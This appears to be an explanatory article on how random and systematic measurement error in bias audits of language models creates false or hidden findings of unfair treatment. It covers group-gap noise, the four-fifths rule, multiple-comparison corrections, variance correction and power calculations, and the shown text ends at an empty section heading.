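# Measurement error in bias audits of language models: how noisy scores lead to false claims of unfair treatment

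## What does a bias audit measure, and where does error enter?

A bias audit tests a language model for social bias, a tendency to treat or describe social groups differently in a way that people regard as unfair. The auditor gives the model test items that mention or imply different groups, such as job applications under different names, and converts the answers into a number called the bias score. This score reflects both the model and measurement error, which is the difference between the score the auditor observed and the score the auditor was trying to measure.

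In an invented example, an auditor gives a model 100 job applications under names typical of group A, then the same 100 under names typical of group B, and asks for a yes or no on each. The model shortlists 57 applicants from group A and 45 from group B. The group gap, the difference between the two groups' scores, is 12 percentage points, and the auditor reports discrimination. A colleague then reruns the audit with the same applications, names and model, and it shortlists 50 from group A and 52 from group B. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get a yes in one run and a no in the next, and the 12-point gap was due only to this randomness. Chance can also hide real bias, because a model that does favor group A can shortlist 50 from group A and 52 from group B in a single audit and pass.

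### The main kinds of audit

The early audits examined word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language system. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. In the word embedding association test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017, the auditor picks two sets of names, say European and African ones, and two sets of attributes, say pleasant and unpleasant words. The test measures how much closer each set of names lies to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, and the bias score is the difference between the two results. The score depends heavily on which words the auditor picks. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that word lists with similar meanings sometimes give contradictory results.

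Stereotype benchmarks are fixed collections of test items, and three of them recur throughout the literature.

- StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), has 16,995 items, each with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless option: "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with "soft", "determined" and "fish" to choose from.
- *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the words identifying the group, and the auditor checks which sentence the model rates as more probable.
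- BBQ, by Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about two people from different groups, with "unknown" always among the options. Half the time the text leaves out the information needed to answer, so that "unknown" is correct.

The scores are simple ratios. On StereoSet it is the percentage of items on which the model rates the stereotype above the anti-stereotype, and the ideal is 50. For BBQ, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gives the usual calculation, with small changes:

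score = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1

An even split gives 0 and a fully stereotyped set of answers gives 1. For questions with missing information, the score is then multiplied by the share of wrong answers. If a model correctly answers "unknown" to 98% of 1,000 such questions, only the other 20 answers determine whether the score is positive or negative.

Developers publish these scores. *Taking a Step Back* (Van der Wal, 2026) lists examples, including BBQ results for several generations of Anthropic's Claude and CrowS-Pairs results for Meta's Llama 2. Google's model card for Gemma 1.0 gives CrowS-Pairs scores of 45.82 for the smaller model and 51.33 for the larger. Van der Wal objects that the card does not explain what such scores represent or how Google set its thresholds.

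Name-swap audits come from labor economics. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names. A gap that large in a sample of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, and it stayed statistically significant when the economists allowed for correlation among callbacks from the same employer or for the same first name.

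In the current version, a language model replaces the employer. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses the same name lists, along with newer ones, to create 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differ only in the name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compares eight combinations of race and gender, with 40 first names for each.

### Observed score, true score and error

All of these audits fit one basic model:

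observed score = true score + systematic error + random error

Random error varies from one measurement to the next and averages out over enough independent measurements. Systematic error pushes the scores the same way each time, and more data does not shrink it. For a group gap, subtract one group's equation from the other's:

observed gap = true gap + difference in systematic errors + difference in random errors

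A systematic error changes the gap between groups only if it differs between them. If a model scores everyone five points too high, the gap stays the same. Names may introduce an error that differs between groups, since an employer might infer social class as well as race from "Latoya". Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by comparing each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who had given their babies that name. Names with better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks. The check is coarse, with eight or nine names in each combination of race and sex, but it does not support the class explanation.

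In the narrowest sense, a language model's "true score" is the average the auditor would get by sending the same items to the same version of the model infinitely many times. In a wider sense, it is the average over all the items, names and wordings that the auditor would have accepted as equally good. Van der Wal goes further and treats a model's social bias as a disposition, a fairly stable property that appears differently under different conditions.

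What counts as error depends on whether the true score is defined narrowly or widely. Suppose a model favors applicants called Emily but no other name in her group. In an audit that uses Emily, the narrow true score includes this preference, while under the wider definition the preference is error that comes from which name the auditor happened to pick.

*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2024) stresses that bias measurement has no ground truth, and that a score can't be interpreted until someone states what the absence of social bias would look like. The paper defines social bias as the divergence of observed associations from a reference, which might be equal treatment of all groups, the make-up of the national workforce, or the model's own training data. A model that links nurses with women exactly as often as its training data does has no social bias relative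 to that data, but a good deal relative to equal treatment.

### Two meanings of "bias", and two ways for a score to fail

Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, which readers may confuse with unfair treatment of social groups. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), for instance, uses "measurement bias" for systematic distortions in scores that are unrelated to the trait under study, such as a score that changes when someone reverses the order of the statements. These distortions need not disadvantage any social group. It is safest to call them "systematic error" and keep "bias" for the social kind.

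Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects real differences rather than random error. Validity is whether the score measures what people take it to measure. A score can be highly reliable and still invalid. For example, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes models that agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Such a model may give the same answers every time, so repeating the test would not reveal a problem, even though the answers show only a tendency to agree.

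*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) separates the habit of agreeing from the trait by using statements worded in both directions. The habit raises agreement with both wordings, while a real trait raises agreement with one and lowers it with the other. Half the sum of the two averages gives the habit, and half the difference gives the trait. Parrish and colleagues built a similar safeguard into BBQ by pairing each negative question ("Who was forgetful?") with its complement ("Who was not forgetful?"), so that a general preference for one group's label is not mistaken for a stereotype.

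Invalid scores can also hide social bias. A model that picks its answers at random gets a stereotype score of 50 on StereoSet, which is the ideal score. To guard against this, Nadeem and colleagues also measure how often the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one. Van der Wal and colleagues note that a small model may look fairer than a large one only because it failed to follow the instructions.

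### Where error enters

Error can enter at every step, starting with the choice of items. *Lost in Translation* (2026) cites earlier findings that many benchmark items do not clearly express a stereotype, and that different bias metrics disagree about the same model. A large benchmark does not prevent these errors by its size alone. BBQ's 58,492 questions come from 325 templates, so a flaw in one template appears in about 180 questions on average.

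The choice of names matters for the same reason. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, callback rates for White women's names ran from 7.9% for Emily to 13.1% for Kristen, and for African-American women's names from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony. An audit using only Emily and Ebony would have found a gap in favor of African-American applicants, while one using only Kristen and Aisha would have found a gap against them more than three times the full study's. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that chance alone could produce such a spread, since they sent only about 200 résumés for each female name and 70 for each male one. In three of the four combinations of race and sex, they could not rule out that all the names had the same underlying callback rate.

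The wording of the instructions is another possible source of error. Researchers have tested models on CrowS-Pairs with questions such as "Which sentence better reflects reality?" and "Which of the provided options is more realistic?" The choice of question should not affect the bias score, but van der Wal and colleagues cite some evidence that it does.

The error in the invented example at the start comes from sampling answers. To capture this error, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* collects ten answers to every BBQ question. Repeated sampling makes the result for those questions more stable, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from choosing those questions and not others.

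Changing the answer format can affect a model's responses about as much as changing an applicant's demographic group. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran found this when they switched between rating and ranking applicants.

The scorer, which can be a classifier, a language model or a person, then turns each answer into a score. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* uses a simple rule that keeps an answer only if it contains exactly one distinct digit from 1 to 3. The paper warns that scores can shift if models differ a lot in how many of their answers the rule keeps.

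Last, the model itself may change. Van der Wal and colleagues note that when a company offers a model only through an online interface, outsiders have no guarantee that it stays the same over time. Two audits of what appears to be the same model, run a few months apart, may have tested different ones.

### An invented audit with eight groups

Nobody knows the true score of a real model, so this example uses an invented one. The model makes yes-or-no shortlisting decisions on résumés under names from eight groups, with 100 decisions per group. Its true shortlisting rate is 50% for every group, so it has no social bias when judged against equal treatment.

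Each decision then behaves like a fair coin toss, and the eight counts will rarely all be 50. One run might give 46, 53, 50, 57, 44, 51, 48 and 55. The highest and lowest groups are 13 points apart entirely because of random error. Random error can also hide a real difference. If the true rate for one group were 40%, its count could still come out at 47, which would not stand out from the rest.

So far, the only source of error in the example is the sampling of answers, but there are others. A group's list may include a name the model happens to favor, or the scorer may misread a hesitant "yes" as a "no" more often in one group than in another. This scoring error would not average out, even with 10,000 decisions per group.

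### The case for borrowing from psychometrics

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology concerned with measuring things that nobody can observe directly. It distinguishes a construct, the thing itself, such as intelligence, from an operationalization, an observable stand-in for it, such as an IQ test. Van der Wal and colleagues propose treating a model's social bias as a construct and each benchmark as an imperfect operationalization of it.

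The reasons for separating validity from reliability are mostly practical. A faulty benchmark that shows little social bias gives a false sense of security. A benchmark with poor validity may still be good for measuring something else, while one with poor reliability may be a sound idea poorly executed. Psychometrics offers checks for telling these faults apart, such as whether the items in a test agree with one another, whether two versions of the test agree, and whether repeating it gives the same result. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) applies similar checks to questionnaires on sexism and racism. It tests reliability with new random seeds, alternate forms and reversed answer options, and tests validity separately, against related questionnaires and practical tasks.

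Some researchers would rather drop the term "bias" as too vague and study specific harms. Van der Wal and colleagues agree that the debate should start with harm, but reply that research on intelligence has advanced without an agreed definition, and that researchers need only state their assumptions. That seems right for reliability, because researchers can test whether a score repeats without first agreeing on what it measures. The argument is harder to apply to validity, because testing validity requires some account of the thing being measured.

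Methods for testing people are also hard to apply to language models. Psychologists can test hundreds of people, but there are few comparable language models. It is also unclear what counts as a single test-taker. Van der Wal suggests that one model under two system prompts, the standing instructions a provider adds, could count as two individuals.

Van der Wal and colleagues point out that when a bias score is unstable, it is often unclear whether the instability comes from the measure or the model. Researchers have trained the same kind of model several times, changing only the random seed that sets its starting point and the order of its training data. Gender bias scores stayed much the same from seed to seed for word vectors, but varied for BERT, an early language model. The scores alone cannot show whether the measure was unreliable for BERT or the seeds produced models that really did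 differ in social bias.

Van der Wal and colleagues suggest comparing a model at neighboring points late in its training, such as 99% and 100%. The model has barely changed in between, so large changes in the score probably come from the measure. An auditor who can only send questions to a finished model cannot make this comparison. If the group gap changes sign when the auditor rephrases the instructions, the test may be unreliable, or the model's treatment of the groups may depend on phrasing. Collecting more answers to the same two phrasings will not show which explanation is right. The auditor has to decide in advance which phrasings count as the same question. For a company that will use only one phrasing, the two may count as different questions.

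## How can noise alone produce a gap between groups?

All eight groups in the invented audit had a true shortlisting rate of 50%, but with 100 decisions per group, the highest and lowest measured rates were 13 percentage points apart. That gap is slightly smaller than the average for an audit of this kind.

Each group's rate has a standard error, the typical size of its random error. For a rate p from n independent decisions:

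standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

Over many audits, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averages more than zero from chance alone, because the auditor picks these two after seeing the results. They are usually one group whose score chance raised and one whose score chance lowered. If the auditor names two groups in advance, the gap between them averages zero, because chance is as likely to raise one group's score as the other's.

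Quality-control engineers use a constant called d2 to find the average size of this gap. Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* defines it as the expected range, highest minus lowest, of N observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The SixSigma R package's *Shewhart Constants for Control Charts* lists d2 as 2.847 for eight observations. Multiplying this by the standard error of 5 points gives an average gap of 14.2 points. The table below repeats the calculation for other numbers of groups, again with a true rate of 50% and 100 decisions per group.

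| Groups | Average gap, highest to lowest | Typical ratio, lowest to highest | Pairs of groups | Expected false alarms at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 0.89 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 10.3 points | 0.81 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 14.2 points | 0.75 | 28 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 16.3 points | 0.72 | 66 | 3.3 |

Some methods define unfairness by the largest gap between groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses the largest signed difference over all pairs of groups. The sign shows which group does worse, but an auditor who computes this difference from observed rates will still overestimate the gap on average.

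### The 0.8 threshold

Many audits divide the lowest group rate by the highest and compare the result with 0.8, a threshold from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidance. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a failure. In the eight-group audit, the highest and lowest rates average about 57% and 43%, a ratio of 0.75. About three-quarters of such audits would fail a model that treats all the groups alike. The auditor would need about 370 decisions per group to reduce that share to one audit in 20.

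The problem is worse when few applicants succeed. If the true rate is 10% and the auditor still collects 100 decisions per group, the standard error falls to 3 points, but the highest and lowest groups typically come out at about 14% and 6%, a ratio of only 0.4.

Even 1,000 trials may be too few. Chang (2024) describes how Bloomberg journalists asked OpenAI's GPT to rank eight equally qualified résumés with names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women. They ran the experiment 1,000 times for each job, so a model unaffected by the names would rank each group first about 125 times. By the same arithmetic as before, the lowest group would average about 109 first places and the highest about 141, a ratio of 0.77. The four-fifths rule would flag such a model more often than not.

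The gap in Bloomberg's main result was much larger than that. GPT ranked names associated with Black women first for a software engineering job 11% of the time, 36% less often than the best-performing group (a ratio of 0.64). Chance would rarely produce a gap that large in 1,000 rankings.

In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, a post on a mock-interview company's blog, Lerner pointed out that Bloomberg had not tested for statistical significance, and reran the numbers with a chi-squared test. This test combines the distances of all eight counts from 125 into a single p-value, the probability of differences at least this large if the model treated all the groups alike. Chance could explain GPT-4's differences in all four jobs, where the p-values ranged from 0.06 to 0.67, but not GPT-3.5's differences for financial analysts or HR specialists.

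The objection about missing tests is sound, but some of the reanalysis is doubtful. Lerner gives a p-value of 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and software engineers, yet rates of 11% and about 17% in 1,000 rankings would give a p-value below 0.05 whatever the rates for the other six groups. The claim in the post's subtitle that ChatGPT "isn't racist" also goes beyond the evidence. Lerner concedes in a footnote that 10,000 rankings might show a difference that 1,000 did not.

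### Testing every pair

An auditor may instead test each pair of groups separately. Eight groups make 28 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the groups are alike. The expected number of false alarms is 28 × 0.05 = 1.4.

The standard error of a gap between two groups is √2 × 5, or 7.1 points, so a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 7.1 = 13.9 points. The largest gap averages 14.2 points and therefore passes the test about half the time. False alarms also tend to cluster, because a group with an unusually low count may differ "significantly" from three or four others at once. An auditor could easily mistake this for a consistent pattern of discrimination.

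The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 28 tests, a p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 28 = 0.0018. This keeps the probability of at least one false alarm across the 28 tests at 5% or less. However, a gap must now reach about 22 points to count as significant, so the audit will miss many real differences.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/28 of 0.05, the second with 2/28 of 0.05, and so on. The auditor then finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold and declares it and all the smaller ones significant. Suppose the four smallest are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.03, and the rest exceed 0.05. The first four thresholds are 0.0018, 0.0036, 0.0054 and 0.0071, so the first three results count as significant, whereas only the first would under Bonferroni.

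Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor declares significant. At a rate of 5%, an auditor who reports 40 differences should expect up to two of them to be false. If none of the groups really differ, every finding is false, and the procedure limits the probability of reporting any to 5%, as Bonferroni does.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can greatly change an audit's results. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analyzed 4 million job applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. The algorithms were classifiers, not language models, and scored applicants on online games. The researchers counted a position as showing adverse impact against a group if the group's selection rate was below 0.8 of the highest group's and the difference was statistically significant.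 Without a correction, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 6.1% against Hispanic applicants. With the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the figures fell to 10.6% and 0.8%.

Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcing the law, because the US regulator can choose to investigate individual employers. Even the corrected figures may be slightly too high, since the comparison is always with the group that came highest, which may have done so partly by luck.

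*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models' accuracy on knowledge questions changed when they were told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a woman or a migrant. Only five of 720 comparisons were significant, and two remained so after a Bonferroni correction. At the 5% level, chance alone could have produced up to 36 on average, so there is little sign that the assigned identity affected accuracy.

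When the same researchers asked models what salary a user should request, the advice often depended on who was asking. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 were significant, while chance alone would produce 20. The models often suggested lower salaries for women than for men and for refugees than for expatriates. Random variation in the answers can't explain so many significant differences, but the result may not hold for other wordings because each comparison used 30 answers per persona to a single wording.

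An auditor who corrects for multiple tests has to decide which tests form a family. Sorokovikova and colleagues corrected for the number of pairs within each type of persona, six for ethnicity and three for migrant status, rather than for all 720. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) applies Benjamini-Hochberg separately to yes-or-no and continuous measures, and never puts unrelated attributes in the same family. Both choices are defensible, but smaller families mean weaker corrections, so an auditor should choose the families before seeing the results.

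The strength of the evidence from a finding that remains significant after correction also depends on which tests are in the family. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tests a medical language model on eight combinations of race and gender, and all 17 of its significant findings remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction. That is strong evidence if the correction covered every test in the audit. If it covered only the 17 results already below 0.05, they would all pass automatically, because the threshold for the largest p-value in a family is 0.05.

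### Why absolute differences are always too large

Auditors comparing many groups often want a single number for how unequally a model treats them. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six formulas for this, including the gap between the highest and lowest groups, the average absolute deviation from the mean, and the variance. All six systematically overestimated the inequality in simulations, and the researchers proved this mathematically for several of them.

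For the average absolute deviation, the proof uses Jensen's inequality. If a function is convex, meaning that its graph bends upward, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. The absolute value has a V-shaped graph and is convex. Write Y for a group's observed score, μ for its true score, and Ȳ and μ̄ for the averages of these over all groups. Then:

average of |Y − Ȳ| ≥ |μ − μ̄|

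Suppose a group's true score equals the overall mean and random error moves it up or down by 5 points with equal probability. The signed deviation averages zero, but the absolute deviation is always 5. If the true deviation is 10 points, the same error gives 5 or 15, which still averages 10. Noise exaggerates gaps most when the true differences are small compared with the noise, so the effect is largest for a model that treats all groups alike.

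A recent audit of five language models shows how misleading this can be. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked the models to explain decisions about pairs of people who differed only in a demographic attribute, and measured the explanations in eight ways, including length, tone and reading level. Veldanda then took the absolute difference between the two explanations in each pair and tested whether the differences were typically greater than zero. The result was significant for every measure, with p-values below 10⁻⁶², and for all 40 combinations of measure and attribute after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

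Absolute differences cannot be negative, and they are zero only if the two explanations score exactly the same. Changing the name can alter a few words of an explanation even when both names belong to the same group. The tiny p-values therefore show that the explanations differ, but not whether one group does worse. Correcting for multiple testing cannot fix this, because every test compares the differences with zero, which is the wrong baseline. A better baseline would be the typical difference between two names from the same group.

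Veldanda also reports signed differences, which do not have this problem. Only four of the 25 were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Explanations for women were longer and gave more reasons than those for men, while explanations for Muslims gave fewer reasons and had a higher reading level than those for Christians. The difference in reasons between Muslims and Christians (p = 0.032) would not remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all 25 tests.

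### How much noise adds to the variance

Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error but not its size. For the variance between groups, Lum and colleagues derive the size exactly. Let there be K groups, and let group k have an observed score Yₖ, a true score μₖ and a standard error σₖ. The observed variance is

V = Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)² ÷ (K − 1)

The sum of squares can be rewritten as ΣYₖ² − KȲ². The average of a squared quantity equals its squared average plus its variance, so random error adds σₖ² to the average of each Yₖ². If the errors of different groups are independent, it also adds Σσₖ² ÷ K² to the average of Ȳ². Altogether, error adds Σσₖ² − Σσₖ² ÷ K to the sum of squares. Dividing by K − 1 gives:

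expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the eight-group example, the true variance is 0 and every squared standard error is 25, so the observed variance will average 25. The auditor will typically see a standard deviation of about 5 points across groups that the model treats identically.

The formula also explains why an attribute with many small groups looks more unfair than one with a few large groups. Suppose a spam filter is correct 80% of the time for everyone, and an auditor tests it on 5,000 messages. Splitting the messages evenly among 15 age groups gives 333 per group and a standard error of 2.2 points. Splitting them among 40 languages gives 125 per group and a standard error of 3.6 points. The observed variance will be almost three times as large for language as for age. The gap between the best and worst groups will average about 15 points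 for language and 8 for age, partly because the standard errors are larger and partly because 40 groups offer more chances of an extreme result. The auditor might wrongly conclude that the filter is less accurate in some languages and spend time trying to fix it.

Groups of uneven size can have the same effect, since the smallest contribute most of the error. With 1,000 messages and the same 80% accuracy, four groups of 250 have an average squared standard error of 6.4 squared percentage points. Groups of 700, 200, 90 and 10 have an average of 47, most of it from the group of 10. Auditors soon end up with very small groups when they combine attributes. In the Adult Income dataset, which is drawn from the US census and often used for testing, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

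Dropping small groups would reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that it could further marginalize already marginalized people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) keeps these groups and replaces fixed thresholds with a hypothesis test that adapts to the size of each group.

### Correcting the variance

Since the expected excess is known, the auditor can subtract it:

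corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine results from many studies have used it widely. In the run that opened this discussion, the eight rates were 46, 53, 50, 57, 44, 51, 48 and 55. Their variance is 19.7, and subtracting the average squared standard error of 24.8 gives a corrected variance of −5.1. A true variance can't be negative, so Lum and colleagues follow the usual convention of reporting a negative estimate as 0.

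Auditors commonly use the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain a corrected number is. The auditor draws 100 decisions at random from each group's 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor recalculates the variance from this sample, repeats the process many times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval.

Resampling fails badly here, even with the corrected variance. A group's original rate already contains random error, and resampling adds about the same amount again. In the eight-group example, the variance between resampled rates averages about 50, with 25 from the original error and 25 from the resampling. The correction subtracts only 25, which leaves an estimate of about 25 when the true variance is 0.

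Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both. If Y* is a group's resampled rate and n its number of decisions, the error to subtract for that group is

2Y*(1 − Y*) ÷ n − Y*(1 − Y*) ÷ n²

The first term is twice the usual squared standard error, and the second is an adjustment that hardly matters unless the group is tiny. The "double-corrected" variance is the variance of the resampled rates minus the average of this quantity over all groups.

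The researchers tested the three versions in four situations, running 1,000 simulations of each with 100 groups. In the "equal" cases, every group had a true score of 80%, and in the "unequal" cases, the true scores ranged from 10% to 90%. Groups had either 50 members each or between 10 and 90. The table shows how often each 95% interval contained the true variance.

| Situation | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
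|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores, equal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal scores, unequal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal scores, equal group sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal scores, unequal group sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups had the same true score, the uncorrected and once-corrected intervals never contained the true value, so an auditor using either would always have reported a difference between groups. The double-corrected intervals contained it slightly more often than the intended 95% of the time in these cases, and close to 95% of the time in the others.

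Lum and colleagues then used the Adult Income data, which covers 48,842 people from the 1994 census, to train a classifier to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared its performance across five racial groups and eight age groups. White people made up 86% of the test data, and the oldest age group only 0.1%, or about 15 people.

The correction made the most difference to the true positive rate, the share of people earning over $50,000 whom the classifier correctly identified. This calculation leaves out everyone who earned less, which makes the small groups even smaller. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, so an auditor would have reported large disparities with high confidence. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the disparities were no longer statistically significant. With so few people in some groups, the data could not show whether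 the classifier performed equally well for every group.

This was a classifier on census data, but the algebra also applies to language models because it does not depend on what kind of system made the decisions. It does require correct standard errors. Several answers about the same résumé are not independent, so the simple formula for a proportion usually gives a standard error that is too small.

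Subtracting the squared standard error from the variance between group rates also assumes that the groups' errors are independent. Name-swap audits often break this assumption on purpose by using the same résumés for every group. An unusually strong set of résumés then raises every group's rate and leaves the gaps unchanged. If all groups have the same standard error and the errors of any two groups have a correlation of ρ, noise adds only (1 − ρ) times the squared standard error to the variance. An auditor who subtracts the full squared standard error will remove too much and may erase a real difference.

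## Can noise hide unfair treatment?

Noise can hide a real difference even when the auditor's arithmetic is right. Suppose a model shortlists 50% of applicants from group A and 45% of equally qualified applicants from group B, and an auditor collects 100 independent decisions for each group. As in the eight-group audit, a gap between two groups must reach 13.9 points to be significant. Chance would have to add about 9 points to the true gap of 5, so the auditor finds a significant difference only 11% of the time.

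Statisticians call this probability the power of the test. It depends on the size of the true gap, the standard error and the significance threshold. If the auditor compares eight groups and applies the Bonferroni correction to all 28 pairs, the power to find this gap falls below 1%.

Researchers often aim for a power of 80%. When both rates are close to 50%, the number of decisions this takes per group is:

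n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ gap²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 1,570 decisions per group, and halving the gap quadruples that number.

| True gap | Power with 100 decisions per group | Average size of significant gaps | Decisions per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 17 points | 9,800 |
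| 5 points | 11% | 17 points | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 29% | 18 points | 390 |
| 20 points | 81% | 22 points | 100 |

Name-swap audits can use smaller samples because both groups have the same résumés. If the model gives different answers within 20% of the pairs, about 620 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point gap. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also assumes 20% in its power calculations for an audit of language models. That audit used 766 to 2,500 pairs per concept and detected differences averaging 3.4 points.

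### Why significant gaps come out too large

In the small audit, a measured gap must be at least 13.9 points to be significant, almost three times the true gap of 5. Significant gaps average 17 points, and the average would be about the same if the true gap were 2 or 10. An audit this small can therefore miss most real gaps and still greatly exaggerate the ones it reports. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) points out that whenever power is below 50%, every significant estimate is larger than the true effect.

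Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. It is 1.12 at 80% power but rises quickly once power falls below 50%. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the ratio at about 2.9 for a trial with 13% power, the median in a collection of medical trials.

A significant result can even show a gap in the wrong direction. When the true gap is 2 points, about a fifth of the significant results in the 100-decision audit show the model favoring the group it actually disfavors. When the true gap is 5 points, about 3% do.

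These calculations require a guess at the true gap. Gelman and Carlin advise taking it from outside evidence, since the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has since said he would not use the method in practice and values it mainly as rhetoric. The method gives auditors a reason to distrust a large gap from a small audit, but it can't make a noisy estimate reliable.

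### When an audit finds nothing

If a model shortlists group B 5 percentage points less often than group A, an auditor who checks 100 decisions per group would find no significant difference 89% of the time. Reporting such a result as evidence of fairness is a mistake because, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes, "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable".

The opposite mistake is to treat low power as evidence that social bias is present. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) studied gender differences in essays that students wrote with a language model's help. With a neutral model, the difference was 0.22 standard deviations, but the 41 essays gave 80% power only for differences of at least 0.875. The paper attributes the non-significant result to insufficient power "rather than absent bias". But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so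 the data fit a large difference, no difference, or a moderate one in the other direction. Gelman and Carlin warn that researchers often use after-the-fact power calculations to explain away non-significant results.

Sometimes more data of the same kind would not help either. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) altered concepts such as gender inside language models and watched how the decisions changed. They found that the decisions depended substantially on protected attributes, even where ordinary audits suggested little or no social bias. This suggests that an ordinary audit may miss a dependence because its test items never trigger it. It doesn't prove that the models treat real applicants unfairly, since changing a model's internal state is not the same as changing an applicant's name.

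### Choosing the size in advance

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, explain how to plan an audit with enough power. The auditor defines the population and the measure, then chooses the largest gap to tolerate and the size of gap that the audit should be able to find. A pilot study or an earlier audit supplies the variance within each group. The total sample is then:

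total = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance in A ÷ A's share of the sample + variance in B ÷ B's share) ÷ (gap to find − gap tolerated)²

With equal shares and no tolerated gap, this again gives about 1,570 decisions per group for a 5-point gap. If the auditor tolerates gaps of up to 2 points, they have to distinguish a 5-point gap from a 2-point gap, which takes about 4,360 decisions per group.

The number of people an audit needs also depends on the measure. In an example with a model that predicts income, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to compare true positive rates as to compare rates of positive predictions, because only people who really have a high income count toward a true positive rate.

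In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) tests whether existing bias datasets were large enough by considering a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. An auditor would need more than 11,903 sentences to claim with 95% confidence that this system is biased. That is 3.8 times the 3,160 sentences in WinoBias, then the largest dataset for this purpose. With WinoBias, the auditor could make the claim only if the measured gap were at least 9.75 points.

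These figures come from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its true value without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. For a measured gap d and two groups of equal size, Ethayarajh's formula becomes:

n > (2 × variance + 4d ÷ 3) × 3.69 ÷ d²

Ethayarajh makes very cautious choices, setting the variance at 4, its highest possible value, and d at 0.05. In a trial on data with known differences, the paper's 95% intervals contained the true value every time, even with only 100 examples.

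The usual formula requires far fewer sentences. Detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes 1,570 per group, or 3,140 in all. WinoBias has slightly more than that, so it is probably large enough to detect a 5-point gap if its sentences count as independent. Ethayarajh says a tighter bound may exist but expects current datasets to remain too small for small gaps. The usual formula also supports this, since a 2-point gap would require about 19,600 sentences in all.

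### Testing for equivalence

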